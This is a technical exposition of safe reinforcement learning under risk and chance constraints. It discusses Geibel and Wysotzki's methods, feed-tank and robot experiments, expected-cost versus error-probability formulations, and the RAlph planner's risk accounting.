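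Geibel and Wysotzki therefore suggested keeping two risk estimates for each state, a discounted one for learning and an undiscounted one to compare with ω. In the plant, an agent following this rule would reject every weight above about 0.008 and return to low heat. Its policy would be safe when starting from the normal state, but it would produce only 20.0 tonnes, compared with 24.7 for the best plan within a 5% risk limit.

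### The grid world

Geibel and Wysotzki first tested the algorithm on their grid of 6 by 6 cells, small enough for tables. Error states line two edges of the grid, a move goes in an unintended direction with probability 0.21, and reaching a goal earns 1. One goal is diagonally next to the corner where those two edges meet, and the other is in the opposite corner, far from the error states.

The return had a discount factor of 0.9, and the risk was undiscounted. The risk limit of ω = 0.13 applied to every cell outside the error states, and all of these cells were equally likely starting points. Oscillation is possible because the agent can return to a cell.

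| Policy | Weight ξ | Mean value | Cells outside the error states with risk above 0.13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| minimum risk | 0 | 0.442 | none |
| result of the search | 0.64 | not reported | none |
| maximum value | 4.0 | 0.46 | 2 |

Under the minimum-risk policy, the agent sometimes takes a long route. From the cell at column 3, row 3, for example, it heads for the distant goal, although the other goal is only two moves away. Under the maximum-value policy, it takes more of the short routes, which raises the risk above the limit in two cells, both one step from an error state. The search stopped at ξ = 0.64 with a policy between these two.

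The experiment shows that the search can find a feasible policy that differs from the safest one. It is a weak test of how much such a policy can gain, because even the maximum-value policy improved on the minimum-risk policy by only about 4%.

The algorithm also settled on a policy despite the unequal discount factors, which Geibel and Wysotzki attributed to the learning rate's decline towards zero. Such a decline will stop almost any policy from changing, so this stability doesn't show that the policy was optimal for its weight. The version with discounted risk, which should not oscillate at a fixed weight, arrived at the same policy, and this is somewhat better evidence that the policy was optimal.

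### The feed tank

The larger test used the tank upstream of a distillation column. The column works best with a steady feed, but the tank collects the outflow of several plants, which is small at night and at weekends and large on working days (Li, 2008, *Chance Constrained Process Optimization and Control under Uncertainty*). The operators need special vessels for the excess if the tank gets too full, and they have to run the column on recycled material if it gets too empty.

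Li, Wendt and colleagues (2002), in *Optimal operation of distillation processes under uncertain inflows*, had already solved this problem by mathematical programming. They planned a smooth feed that kept the tank level within its range with a required probability, optimised the column for that feed, and then tested the policies on a pilot column. Geibel and Wysotzki borrowed the tank part of the problem to test their algorithm.

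The run has 16 steps. The tank level y starts at 0.4 and changes according to

next y = y + 0.1 · (inflow − outflow).

At each step, the agent chooses one of 21 outflows between 0.55 and 1.05. The reward is −(outflow − 0.8)², which is highest at the ideal outflow of 0.8. If the level leaves the range from 0.25 to 0.75, an error occurs and the run ends. Return and risk are both undiscounted, and every run ends after at most 16 steps, so tables would satisfy the convergence conditions. However, the states are continuous, so Geibel and Wysotzki used neural networks instead, and the convergence guarantee no longer applies.

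The inflow is normally distributed at each step. Its mean starts at 1.8, falls to 0.2 in the second half of the run and rises to 1.2 at the end. The standard deviation is 0.05, and inflows at neighbouring steps are highly correlated, so an inflow above its mean tends to stay above it.

With a constant outflow of 0.8, the average level would climb to 0.74 after four steps, just below the upper limit. The level's standard deviation is then about 0.02, so it would exceed the limit in roughly 30% of runs. To lower the risk, the agent must release more than the ideal amount early on, which reduces the return.

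### Results against mathematical programming

Geibel and Wysotzki trained two kinds of controller. One observes the time and the tank level before each decision. The other doesn't observe the level, so it produces a fixed list of 16 outflows, like the plan of Li and colleagues. They trained each kind ten times and tested every learned policy in 1,000 runs. The table gives the average sum of squared deviations from the ideal outflow, so smaller numbers are better, with the standard deviation over the ten trainings in brackets.

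| Method | Observes the level | ω = 0.2 | ω = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | no | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| learned controller | yes | 0.0076 (0.0019) | 0.0200 (0.0048) |
| learned list of outflows | no | 0.0104 (0.0003) | 0.0622 (0.0047) |

The learned controller that observes the level had 38% less deviation than the plan of Li and colleagues at ω = 0.2 and 59% less at ω = 0.1. This comparison favours the controller because it can adjust during the run, whereas the plan is a fixed list. It is fairer to compare the plan with the learned fixed list, which had 15% less deviation at ω = 0.2 but 29% more at ω = 0.1.

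It is a little odd that the learned list did better at ω = 0.2. If both methods could use the same range of outflows, a programming method that can choose any value in that range should do at least as well as a learner limited to 21 values. Li and colleagues' plan may not have been quite optimal, or the risks of the two lists may have differed slightly. The test runs also have some sampling error.

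In practice, risk and value both rose with the weight ξ, but not smoothly, because training gave somewhat different results each time. Geibel and Wysotzki found it better to compare all the policies they had learned and, among those within the risk limit, choose the one with the highest value rather than the one with the largest ξ.

The learning method's main advantage was that it applied to more problems. It needs only samples from the process, whereas the method of Li and colleagues relied on linear dynamics and normally distributed inflows. To demonstrate this, Geibel and Wysotzki added limits on the concentrations of both substances in the tank. These concentrations follow a nonlinear equation, and the agent can influence them only through the outflow. The inflow concentrations also had two typical levels, one for each half of the runs.

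The algorithm again found policies with many combinations of risk and value, but the lowest risk among them was 0.062, so none met a 5% limit. There was no result from another method to compare with on this version, so it's unclear how much of that risk a better method could have avoided.

Geibel and Wysotzki listed the usual weaknesses of learning with neural networks: long training, possible divergence and suboptimal policies. An engineer has no guarantee in advance and can only estimate a policy's risk after training.

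### What the agent cannot observe

When the agent could observe the tank level, its lowest risk was 0 in the test runs of all ten trainings. When it couldn't, the average was 0.01.

An agent that doesn't observe the level can't respond to unexpected inflows. Suppose the inflow is 0.1 above its mean at every step, and after ten steps the level is 0.1 higher than planned. A controller that observes the level releases more, while one that follows a fixed list of actions doesn't adjust. Since the inflows are correlated, such deviations tend to add up rather than cancel out.

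However, the missing information explains only part of the difference. Li and colleagues' plan didn't use the level either, yet they reported a lowest risk of 0.001. This is plausible because the level's standard deviation after 16 steps is only about 0.07 under a fixed list, and the limits are 0.25 from the middle of the range. Most of the learned list's risk of 0.01 therefore seems to come from the difficulty of learning the list.

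That difficulty is related to the Markov condition, which fails if the agent knows only the time, because the time doesn't determine the chance of an error. If the outflow has been zero since the start, for example, the tank is probably close to overflowing, but the agent can't infer this from the time alone. Geibel and Wysotzki therefore added all past outflows to the state, which restores the Markov condition. By the last decision, the state contains 15 past outflows, and the network has to learn the risk of a huge number of possible histories.

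The inflows are correlated, so past levels help to predict the next inflow, and the current observed level alone doesn't fully describe the process. When Geibel and Wysotzki added the two previous levels to the state, the weighted score improved for many values of ξ. Adding only one previous level helped less. They expected the full history to be even better in principle, but harder for the network to learn. For the version with concentrations, they assumed that measurements of the inflow or past values would reduce the lowest risk of 0.062, but they didn't test this.

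Andrieu, Henrion and Römisch (2009), in *A model for dynamic chance constraints in hydro power reservoir management*, study a reservoir whose water level must stay between two limits throughout a period with a given probability. In a static model, the operator fixes all releases in advance. In a dynamic model, each release is a function of the inflows observed so far. A fixed release is a special case of such a function, so the best dynamic policy is at least as good as the best static one. But finding a function for each stage is much harder than finding a number, so they use step functions instead. Their numerical results cover only two and three stages.

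### Why a return-based method did not respond

Geibel and Wysotzki also applied a method that defines risk through the return. Neuneier and Mihatsch (1999), in *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, changed Q-learning so that disappointments and pleasant surprises count differently. In ordinary Q-learning, the surprise is the difference d between the new estimate and the old entry:

d = r + γ · max Q(x′, u′) − Q(x, u).

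Neuneier and Mihatsch multiply d by 1 + κ if it is negative and by 1 − κ if it is positive, where κ lies between −1 and 1. With κ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, d = −8 lowers the entry by 1.2, whereas d = 8 raises it by only 0.4. The agent therefore avoids actions with uncertain results. At κ = 0 the method is ordinary Q-learning, and as κ approaches 1 it approaches the worst-case criterion.

The method behaved as intended on the problem Neuneier and Mihatsch designed it for. They simulated a share price that usually rises but can fall suddenly, especially when it is high. As κ increased, the agent bought shares in fewer situations, and at κ = 1 it never bought any. Moderate values of κ reduced the losses without significantly affecting the gains.

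In the tank task, every value of κ leads to the same policy, which always releases 0.8 and overfills the tank in roughly 30% of runs. The reward depends only on the outflow, so this policy gets a return of exactly 0, the highest possible, in every run, whatever the tank level. It therefore has the best average, the best worst case and no variance, and its Q-values produce no prediction errors for κ to reweight.

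This result depends on how Geibel and Wysotzki set up the reward. They gave error states a value of 0, reasoning that once the controller had broken the limit, it could release the ideal amount for the rest of the run. If they had penalized errors, the return would have varied and κ would have had an effect, so the experiment doesn't show that return-based methods are worse at controlling tanks. But the user would still not know which κ corresponds to a risk of 10%.

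### Geibel's follow-up methods

In 2006, Geibel moved from error states to a more general problem, in which every action has a cost as well as a reward. His example is a robot that should collect as many items as possible without running out of energy. The user can limit either the expected total cost or the probability that the total cost of a run exceeds a budget. Geibel compared the linear program from the previous section with three learning methods. Each has a parameter that the user varies until the policy meets the limit.

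The weighted method is a simplified version of the 2005 algorithm. With costs c counted as negative rewards, the agent maximises the return from the combined reward

ξr + (1 − ξ)c,

where ξ now lies between 0 and 1. Since both parts have the same discount factor, this is an ordinary MDP for any fixed ξ, and Q-learning can solve it without the risk of oscillation.

The recursive method goes back to Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998), who studied problems where a second return has to reach a minimum. Exceeding the minimum has no further benefit, so the method caps the return at a threshold. To apply the idea to costs, Geibel had to add a constant to make them all positive. It isn't obvious how to adjust the threshold for this constant, so the user has to find it by trial and error.

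The third method adds the cost so far to the state, along with the time if costs are discounted. When the total cost exceeds the budget, the agent enters an error state and receives a penalty. Unlike an agent that sees only the original state, the robot can now behave differently with a full battery than with a nearly empty one. However, the agent has to learn a much larger table. With 30 original states, 20 cost intervals and 50 time steps, the table covers 30,000 states instead of 30.

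Geibel tested the methods on 20 randomly generated MDPs in which actions with high rewards also tended to have high costs. For each method, he plotted the combinations it could reach of return and probability of exceeding the cost limit. The weighted method performed about as well as the linear program. The recursive method gave acceptable but less stable results. The method with the enlarged state did worst, and none of the learning strategies he tried for it helped. He attributed its poor performance to the size of the state space and the rounding of costs into intervals.

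Geibel compared the methods qualitatively and printed the curves for only five of the 20 MDPs. He concluded that the linear program was the best choice for a known model and that the weighted method was good for an unknown model, although it needed more computing time. The recursive method remained untested on problems with a required minimum, the kind it was designed for.

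## Constraints on expected cost and what they say about the probability of error

A constraint on Geibel's robot could limit either its expected total cost or the probability that the cost exceeds a budget. Much of the later work on safe reinforcement learning limits the expected cost, often assigning a cost of 1 to each step the agent spends in an error state. The constraint then limits the average number of steps in error states, which can differ greatly from the probability of entering one.

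### Counting unsafe steps

Let K be the number of steps that a run spends in error states. The per-step cost limits the average, E[K], while the risk ρ is the probability that K is at least 1. Since K is at least 1 in every run with an error and 0 in every other run, ρ can't exceed E[K]. More exactly,

E[K] = ρ · L,

where L is the average number of unsafe steps in the runs that have any.

Suppose policy A enters an error state in 1% of runs and then stays there for 50 steps, while policy B enters one for a single step in half of its runs. Both average 0.5 steps in an error state per run, but B's risk is 50 times A's.

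An owner who accepts a risk of 0.05 could require E[K] ≤ 0.05. This guarantees ρ ≤ 0.05, but it rules out A, whose risk is 0.01. If every error lasts 50 steps, the limit allows errors in at most 0.1% of runs. Requiring E[K] ≤ 0.05 is equivalent to requiring ρ ≤ 0.05 if no run can contain more than one unsafe step, for example because it ends at the first error.

Raising the budget to 0.5 admits A, but also B. At a budget of 1 the guarantee disappears, because a policy that makes exactly one visit in every run meets the budget with a risk of 1. Larger budgets give no guarantee either. A policy that averages 25 unsafe steps in runs of 1,000 steps has a risk of at least 2.5%, since no run can contain more than 1,000 unsafe steps, but its risk could be as high as 100%.

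An engineer might measure L for one policy and set the budget to ωL, but L can change when the agent learns a new policy. The agent can lower E[K] by leaving error states faster as well as by avoiding them, so it can stay within the budget while making shorter, more frequent errors.

E[K] is the better measure when harm grows with the time spent in the error state. An overloaded power line, for example, gets hotter the longer the overload lasts, so its owner may be right to treat A and B as equally bad. If the harm occurs on entering the error state, as in a collision, the constraint should be on ρ.

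### Seven ways to write a safety constraint

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish seven common formulations. All of them maximise the expected return of a run of fixed length and differ only in the constraint. The last column of the table shows what each implies for ρ if costs are undiscounted and equal 1 in error states and 0 elsewhere. The symbol d is a cost budget, and dₜ is a budget for step t.

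| Constraint | Requirement | Guarantee for ρ |
|---|---|---|
| expected total cost | average total cost of a run at most d | ρ ≤ d, so none if d ≥ 1 |
| expected visits | average number of visits to unsafe states at most d | ρ ≤ d, so none if d ≥ 1 |
| joint chance constraint | probability of any visit to an unsafe state at most ω | ρ ≤ ω |
| expected cost per step | average cost at each step t at most dₜ | ρ at most the sum of all dₜ |
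| total cost, almost surely | total cost at most d with probability 1 | ρ = 0 if d < 1, otherwise none |
| cost per step, almost surely | cost of every step at most d with probability 1 | ρ = 0 if d < 1, otherwise none |
| the same with a changing limit | cost of each step t at most dₜ with probability 1 | ρ = 0 if every dₜ < 1 |

The joint chance constraint is Geibel's limit on risk, applied to a run of fixed length. The limit on expected cost per step is much weaker, because it applies to each step separately. If every run has 20 steps and exactly one error, equally likely at any step, the probability of error at each step is 0.05, so a limit of 0.05 per step is met even though the risk is 1.

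The three almost-sure constraints suit tasks in which no error is acceptable. Wachi and colleagues mention planetary exploration and medical treatment. Their example for the constraint with a changing limit is a car on a road where the speed limit varies. If every action carries some chance of error, no policy can satisfy a constraint that requires ρ = 0.

Wachi and colleagues say the expected-cost constraint is popular because the total cost, like the return, is a sum over steps. Methods based on a Lagrange multiplier therefore apply directly if the cost and return share a discount factor. The paper describes the joint chance constraint as quite hard to solve directly, so most work on it uses approximations or extra assumptions, such as known linear dynamics. One approximation replaces the probability ρ of entering an error state with the expected number of visits E[K], which is an upper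 bound on ρ.

Geibel and Wysotzki's one-time cost r̄ also makes ρ an expected total cost, so the difficulty comes only partly from the form of the problem. The one-time cost gives the learner much less information than a per-step cost. It records only one error per run, whereas a per-step cost records every unsafe step, and an engineer can extend the per-step cost to steps that merely come close to an error.

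### Converting a probability over the whole run

Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, start from the joint chance constraint. A learner can estimate the probability of an error from sample runs, but they see no straightforward way to optimise a policy with respect to it. For a run with N steps, they therefore use the average probability of being safe:

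U = (1/N) · Σ P(xₜ ∉ Φ),

where the sum runs over all N steps. Each term is the expected value of a reward that is 1 in a safe state and 0 in an error state, so standard learning methods can handle U.

Requiring U ≥ 1 − ω would not be enough. A policy that makes one unsafe step in every run of 1,000 steps has U = 0.999 and a risk of 1. Paternain and colleagues tighten the requirement to

U ≥ 1 − ω/N.

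Since N · (1 − U) is the expected number of unsafe steps, this is the same as E[K] ≤ ω, and it implies ρ ≤ ω.

The tightened problem may have no solution even if the original one does. Paternain and colleagues show that a solution exists if some policy has a risk of at most ω/N, because such a policy can't average more than ω unsafe steps. For ω = 0.05 and N = 1,000, that is a risk of 0.00005. A policy whose errors are brief can have a higher risk and still meet the tightened constraint. The limit on risk is lower for a robot that can't get up after a fall. If it is equally likely to fall at any time, an average fall leaves it on the ground for about 500 steps, so it can fall in at most about one run in 10,000.

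For tasks without a fixed end, they discount the unsafe steps, so the limit has to be tighter, as it does for discounted risk:

Σ γᵗ · P(xₜ ∈ Φ) ≤ γᵀ · ω.

Requiring the expected discounted cost to be at most ωγ^T guarantees a risk of at most ω up to step T, but not afterwards. With γ = 0.99, ω = 0.05 and T = 500, this limit on the cost is only 0.00033.

The agent can learn from a single reward that includes a bonus for each safe step, and the algorithm adjusts the size of the bonus during training. If the class of policies is rich enough, the multiplier approach performs arbitrarily close to the best solution of the converted problem, but that solution may still be much worse than the best policy with ρ ≤ ω.

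### A cost function for humanoids and drones

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita et al., 2026) applies a similar conversion to real robots. Each unsafe step has a cost of 1 − ω/N and each safe step a cost of −ω/N, and the expected total must be at most 0. The humanoid robot makes 50 decisions a second in runs of ten seconds, so N is 500. With ω = 0.1, an unsafe step has a cost of 0.9998 and a safe one −0.0002. Without discounting, the total for a run with K unsafe steps is K − 0.1, so the constraint is again E[K] ≤ ω. A cost limit of zero therefore allows an average of up to 0.1 unsafe steps per run.

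Training uses a smoothed cost. In a safe state, it rises from about −0.0002 towards 0 as the robot gets closer to the edge of the safe set, which gives the agent a signal before it makes an error. The smoothed cost is never below the original, so the constraint remains sufficient.

They also discount the cost with γ = 0.99, because this worked better in practice. Discounting weakens the guarantee from ρ ≤ ω to ρ ≤ κω, where

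κ = (1 + γ⁻¹ + γ⁻² + … + γ⁻⁽ᴺ⁻¹⁾)/N.

The factor κ arises because the credits for safe steps come mostly from early in the run, while an error on the last step has a weight of only γᴺ⁻¹. The table gives the resulting upper bound on the risk for each of the two robots. The drone makes 100 decisions a second, also in ten-second runs.

| Discount factor γ | Humanoid: ω = 0.1, N = 500 | Drone: ω = 0.05, N = 1,000 |
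|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| 0.9999 | 0.103 | 0.053 |
| 0.999 | 0.130 | 0.086 |
| 0.99 | 3.0 | 115 |

A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no information at γ = 0.99, the value used in the experiments. A tighter proof wouldn't fix this, because the constraint itself permits unsafe behavior. With the unsmoothed cost, a humanoid that is certain to be unsafe on the last two steps of every run has a discounted count of 0.013 unsafe steps, which is below the 0.020 the constraint allows. Mestres and colleagues note that a designer can restore the guarantee by dividing the allowance ω/N by κ. For the humanoid, this would reduce the allowance to about a thirtieth of its current value.

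The training code used by Mestres and colleagues probably comes closer to the undiscounted constraint than these figures suggest. It estimates the cost from segments of 24 or 32 steps taken as the runs proceed, and it discounts within each segment rather than from the start of the run, so a late error doesn't automatically get a tiny weight. But the estimates have biases of unknown size, and Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't meet all the assumptions of their theorems.

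Even without discounting, the constraint is sufficient but not necessary for ρ ≤ ω. Policy A, which averages 0.5 unsafe steps, would violate it, although A's risk of 0.01 is well below 0.1.

The theory of Mestres and colleagues also covers limiting ρ directly. When they did this, learning tended to stall, which they tentatively attribute to the sparse signal. A humanoid run of 500 actions yields one bit of safety information, and the learner has to work out which action caused the error.

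#### The robot tests

The algorithm builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that changes a policy in small steps. At each update, it estimates how PPO's proposed change would affect the safety cost. If the effect is acceptable, it keeps the change. Otherwise, it computes the closest acceptable one. Each policy was trained in simulation on four tasks.

| Task | Safe set | ω | Training steps |
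|---|---|---|---|
| humanoid walking | base at least 0.67 m high, roll within 0.35 rad, pitch within 0.5 rad, centre of pressure within the support area of the feet | 0.1 | 520 million |
| humanoid squatting | base at least 0.4 m high | 0.1 | 590 million |
| humanoid crawling | base and head at most 0.2 m high | 0.1 | 790 million |
| drone flight | at least 0.1 m from obstacles and the arena's edge | 0.05 | 790 million |

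Over five training runs per method, the constrained walking policy had substantially fewer violations than plain PPO and eventually earned a comparable reward. The squatting and crawling policies stayed within the height limits, but plain PPO did not.

On the squatting task, Mestres and colleagues also compared their algorithm with constrained policy optimization (CPO), an established method for limiting expected cost. Their algorithm was safer and performed the task better. It was also safer than PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and earned a very similar reward. PPO with a fixed penalty did about as well as their algorithm when the penalty was the right size, but that size depended heavily on the task, and there was no clear way to choose it in advance.

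For the drone, the comparison policy's training already included penalties for entering the safety margin and for collisions. The constrained policy achieved a similar return with a low violation rate. Larger penalties made the comparison method's training unstable, although more careful tuning might have improved it.

The learned policies then controlled a Unitree G1 humanoid and a Crazyflie drone without further training, and the drone avoided two approaching obstacles. These results are good evidence that the method is practical for complex robots, but weaker evidence that it keeps risk within the limit, because the violation rates appear only as training curves and the hardware demonstrations include no measured failure rate.

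### Limiting the chance of exceeding a budget

A designer can also keep the total cost but limit its probability of exceeding a budget instead of its average:

P(Σ γᵗ · costₜ > d) ≤ ω.

If the cost is 1 in error states and 0 elsewhere, a budget of d = 0 gives Geibel's limit on risk, because a run's total cost, discounted or not, is above zero exactly when the run contains an error.

A positive budget allows some errors. Without discounting, A and B both satisfy a budget of 10 unsafe steps at ω = 0.05, because A exceeds it in 1% of runs and B never does. With discounting, a budget too small to allow an early error can still allow a late one. For γ = 0.95 and d = 0.5, a single unsafe step exceeds the budget only if it occurs by step 13, because 0.95¹³ is 0.513 and 0.95¹⁴ is 0.488.

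*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* contains a method for learning policies under such a constraint when the transition probabilities are unknown. The learner has a simulator that it can start from any state, and proceeds as follows:

1. Add the remaining budget and the current step to the state. Round each cost up and the initial budget down, and reserve a small part of the budget for costs after the last step considered. These approximations can only overstate the probability of exceeding the budget.
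2. Draw the same number of sample transitions for every pair of state and action.
3. For each candidate policy, compute the probability of exhausting the budget, working backwards from the last step. Whenever the calculation averages over next states, use the worst transition probabilities that are still compatible with the samples.
4. Among the candidates whose computed probability is below ω by a chosen margin, take the one with the highest estimated return. If there are none, return no policy.

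The probability from step 3 is the "certificate", an upper bound on the true probability that holds with high confidence. The uncertainty concerns only the individual transitions, so one set of samples covers all candidate policies, and the learner can choose among them after seeing the data without invalidating the bound. The number of samples needed to establish safety grows with the inverse square of the margin, so halving the margin requires about four times as many. The guarantee assumes that each action has only a few possible next states and that a separate solver can find the best certified policy, which can be computationally hard.

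The method needs a small change for error states. It subtracts the reserve for late costs before the run starts, so a budget of zero counts as exhausted from the beginning. For runs of fixed length, an engineer could replace the remaining budget with the safety bit b and keep the worst-case calculation.

#### Tests against an expected-cost limit

The tests compare this method with a limit on the expected cost that gives the same guarantee. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a non-negative cost exceeds d is at most its expected value divided by d. Keeping the expected cost at or below ωd therefore keeps this probability at or below ω.

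| | Artificial chain of states | Battery in a power grid |
|---|---|---|
| requirement | cost above 0.50 in at most 13% of runs | cost above 0.30 in at most 15% of runs |
| sufficient limit on the average cost | 0.065 | 0.045 |
| deterministic candidate policies | 256 | 145 |
| best return under the limit on the probability | 4.404 | 4.464 |
| return learned under that limit | 4.400 | 4.464 |
| return learned under the limit on the average cost | 3.908 | 4.455 |

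In the chain, the agent passes through eight states and chooses in each between a safe action and a risky one with a higher reward. Either action can lead to a bad state, which has a cost of 1 before discounting. The run usually passes the last choice within about eight steps, so the discounted cost of a visit to the bad state is typically at least 0.95⁸, or 0.66. A policy that entered the bad state with the full 13% probability allowed would have an expected cost of roughly 0.086 or more, above the limit of 0.065. With 8 million samples per state and action, the policies learned under the limit on probability had returns about 13% higher than those learned under the limit on expected cost.

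In the second test, the agent charges and discharges a battery in a simulated 14-bus power network, and the cost measures the overload of the lines. The gain in return was only about 0.2%, but the methods differed more in how much data they needed. With 1,500 samples per state and action, the certificate method returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials, and with 5,000 it found the best candidate every time. The expected-cost method returned no policy with up to 10,000 samples and needed 20,000 to return one in every trial. All 599 policies that the certificate method returned met their limit under the true transition probabilities.

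The amount of data is still considerable. Choosing from a list of 145 policies takes 1.3 million transitions, because the grid model has 176 states and 5 actions and each state-action pair is sampled 1,500 times. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* describes a separate learning method that needs neither the list nor a model and adjusts a randomised policy directly from sample runs. On the artificial chain, this method used 168 million runs to train eight numbers, one for the probability of the risky action in each state.

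The policy it selected exceeded the cost budget in 12.6% of runs, within the limit of 13%, and a further 602,267 runs confirmed that it was acceptable. Its return was 4.295, compared with 4.510 for the best randomised policy found by numerical search. It is therefore possible to learn under a limit on the probability itself, but these tests are far smaller than controlling a humanoid.

### Training with one constraint and judging by another

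An engineer can use one quantity for training and another for acceptance. The agent can learn from a smoothed per-step cost, which provides information even in runs without an error, and the engineer can then measure ρ in separate runs. If ρ is well below ω, the engineer loosens the budget and trains again. Unlike a penalty, a budget below 1 on the undiscounted cost also limits the risk before any measurement, provided that the trained policy meets the budget.

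However, adjusting the budget may never lead to the best policy. Suppose the only available policies are A, with a return of 8 and a risk of 0.01, and B, with a return of 10 and a risk of 0.5. If the risk limit ω is 0.05, the owner wants A. But both policies average 0.5 unsafe steps, so every budget that admits A also admits B, and an agent that maximises return will choose B. Charging the cost only once per run separates the two, because each policy's average cost then equals its risk. If training with the one-time cost stalls, the engineer can start with the per-step cost and switch once the agent makes few errors, though none of these experiments tests that combination.

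## How a permitted risk is spent during a run, and policies that fail on purpose

A limit on ρ applies to the risk at the start of a run, so the policy may later reach states where an error is much more likely. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a run continues from a state with a risk of 0.10 or from one with a risk of 0. Before the toss, the risk is 0.5 · 0.10 + 0.5 · 0 = 0.05. The policy meets a limit of ω = 0.05, even though half of its runs go through a state with twice that risk.

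### How the risk changes along a run

The current risk is the probability that a run will contain an error, given everything that has happened in it so far. It starts at ρ, rises and falls with chance events during the run, and ends at 1 if the run contains an error and at 0 otherwise. At each step, the current risk equals the expected risk at the next step, so its average over all runs stays at ρ.

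This limits how often the current risk can get high. With ρ = 0.05, at most 10% of runs ever reach a current risk of 0.5 or more, because at least half of those runs go on to enter an error state and only 5% of all runs do.

In the toy plant, the best plan from the normal state under a 5% limit uses full heat on the first two days and, with probability 0.85, on the third. If the plant is still normal after the first day, the current risk drops to 0.034. If it has become hot, the current risk is 0.115, but the operator keeps running. Under the same limit, the operator of a plant that started hot would have to stop half of the time. The first operator can continue because the plant is hot after the first day in only a fifth of all runs, so a risk of 0.115 at that point adds only 0.023 to the risk at the start.

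### Replanning with a fresh limit

Many controllers make a new plan at every step and carry out only its first action, a method called model predictive control. *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (Wang and Gros, 2021) studies such a controller under a limit on the probability of any violation during the whole mission. Classic versions limit the probability of a violation separately at each time step. Wang and Gros instead track the probability of staying safe for the rest of the mission, which their method preserves on average, although it can fall in an individual run.

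A controller that reapplies the original ω each time it replans loses this property. If it replans ten times and each plan uses its full risk allowance of 0.05 before the next begins, the total risk is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40.

The damage can be less obvious. Suppose the plant's operator makes a new plan every morning with a fresh 5% limit. Whenever the plant is normal, the best plan starts with full heat and relies on days of low heat later. The operator uses full heat, then replans the next morning, and so never gets to the days of low heat. Whenever the plant is hot, the fresh limit lets the operator keep running only half of the time.

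| Operator of a plant that starts normal | V (tonnes) | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| makes one plan and follows it | 24.7 | 0.050 |
| replans every day with a fresh 5% limit | 21.1 | 0.091 |

Each daily plan meets the limit, but the resulting policy exceeds it. The policy also produces less than the original plan, because the operator now risks full heat when it brings in little and stops a hot plant that the original plan would have kept running.

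To replan correctly, the operator has to divide the permitted risk among the possible next states. If the limit is ω today and the operator takes action u in state x, the limits ω(x′) for tomorrow must satisfy

Σ p(x′ | x, u) · ω(x′) ≤ ω,

where an error state always takes up a full 1. Different states can get different limits, as the 0.034 and 0.115 in the plant's original plan show.

### RAlph

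Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, built a planner called RAlph that updates its risk limit in this way. The name combines "risk" with AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Like AlphaZero, RAlph looks ahead from the current state and uses a learned predictor to judge the positions at which it stops looking. Its predictor estimates the risk of each state as well as its return. At every move, the planner does the following:

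1. It simulates possible continuations and stores them in a search tree. The simulations favour actions that have done well so far or that the planner has rarely tried.
2. It solves a linear program over this tree. The unknowns are the probabilities of reaching each node and taking each action there. The program maximises the expected return while keeping the expected risk, including the predicted risk beyond the tree, within the current limit.
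3. It draws an action from the probabilities that the program assigns to the first move, and observes the next state.
4. It updates the limit. From the old limit, it subtracts the risk reserved for outcomes that did not occur, and it divides the rest by the probability of the outcome that did.
5. It discards the branches that are no longer possible and starts again.

The linear program stays small because it covers only the sampled tree instead of the whole model.

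Brázdil and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that can either leave or gamble. Leaving pays nothing and ends the run harmlessly. Gambling pays 1 and leads to an error state with probability 0.5, and otherwise back to the start. The discount factor is 0.95 and the limit is ω = 0.6. Suppose the tree is one move deep and the predictor is still inaccurate. It gives the starting state a risk of 0.4 and a future return of 1, and it gives the harmless exit a risk of 0.1. If g is the probability of gambling, the program is

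maximise 0.5g · 1.95 + 0.5g · 1

subject to 0.5g · 0.4 + 0.5g · 1 + (1 − g) · 0.1 ≤ 0.6.

The constraint simplifies to 0.1 + 0.6g ≤ 0.6, so the agent gambles with probability 5/6.

Suppose that an agent has gambled with probability 1 and survived, and let r be its risk from here on. Its risk from the start was 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · r, which is at most 0.6 only if r is at most 0.2, so the new limit is 0.2. A second gamble carries a risk of 0.5, so the agent may take it with probability 0.4 if it leaves afterwards. A planner that kept the limit at 0.6 would allow another gamble after every success, and the agent would keep gambling until it lost.

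If the agent gambles only with probability 5/6, the rule in step 4 gives a higher limit after a success, (0.6 − 5/12)/(5/12) = 0.44. Runs in which the agent leaves carry no risk, so the runs in which it gambles can use their share of the permitted risk. The printed pseudocode divides by the estimated risk of the new state instead of its probability. That wouldn't give the 0.2 in the example, so the example seems to show the intended rule.

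#### Where the accounting can go wrong

In their experiments, Brázdil and colleagues made an optimistic assumption in step 4. RAlph reserved only the lowest achievable risk for each outcome that did not occur. Suppose a fair coin leads to one of two states, and in each the agent can choose any risk from 0 to 0.10. With ω = 0.05, the planner reserves nothing for tails when the coin shows heads, so the limit after heads is 0.05/0.5 = 0.10. The limit after tails is also 0.10, so the agent can take a total risk of 0.10. To stay within 0.05, the planner would have to decide before the toss how much risk to allow after each result.

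Errors in the predictor can also make RAlph miscalculate how much of the permitted risk remains. If the estimates are so pessimistic that no solution of the linear program meets the limit, RAlph raises the limit to the lowest risk it can find in the tree. Brázdil and colleagues acknowledge that they lose formal guarantees by using a predictor. They recommend an exact method where guarantees matter more than handling large models, though the largest model they cite for that method had 752 states.

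#### The 2020 experiments

The experiments compared RAlph with RAMCP, an earlier planner that searches similarly but has no learned predictor. In the mazes, a robot collects gold, loses a little reward with every step, and may be destroyed by traps in some cells. In the other task, an agent tries to increase its wealth by choosing between a safer and a riskier action, and it fails if the wealth runs out. The table shows averages over 1,000 test runs.

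| Task | States | ω | RAMCP: return | RAMCP: risk | RAlph: return | RAlph: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small maze | 20 | 0.10 | 30.8 | 0.082 | 46.8 | 0.094 |
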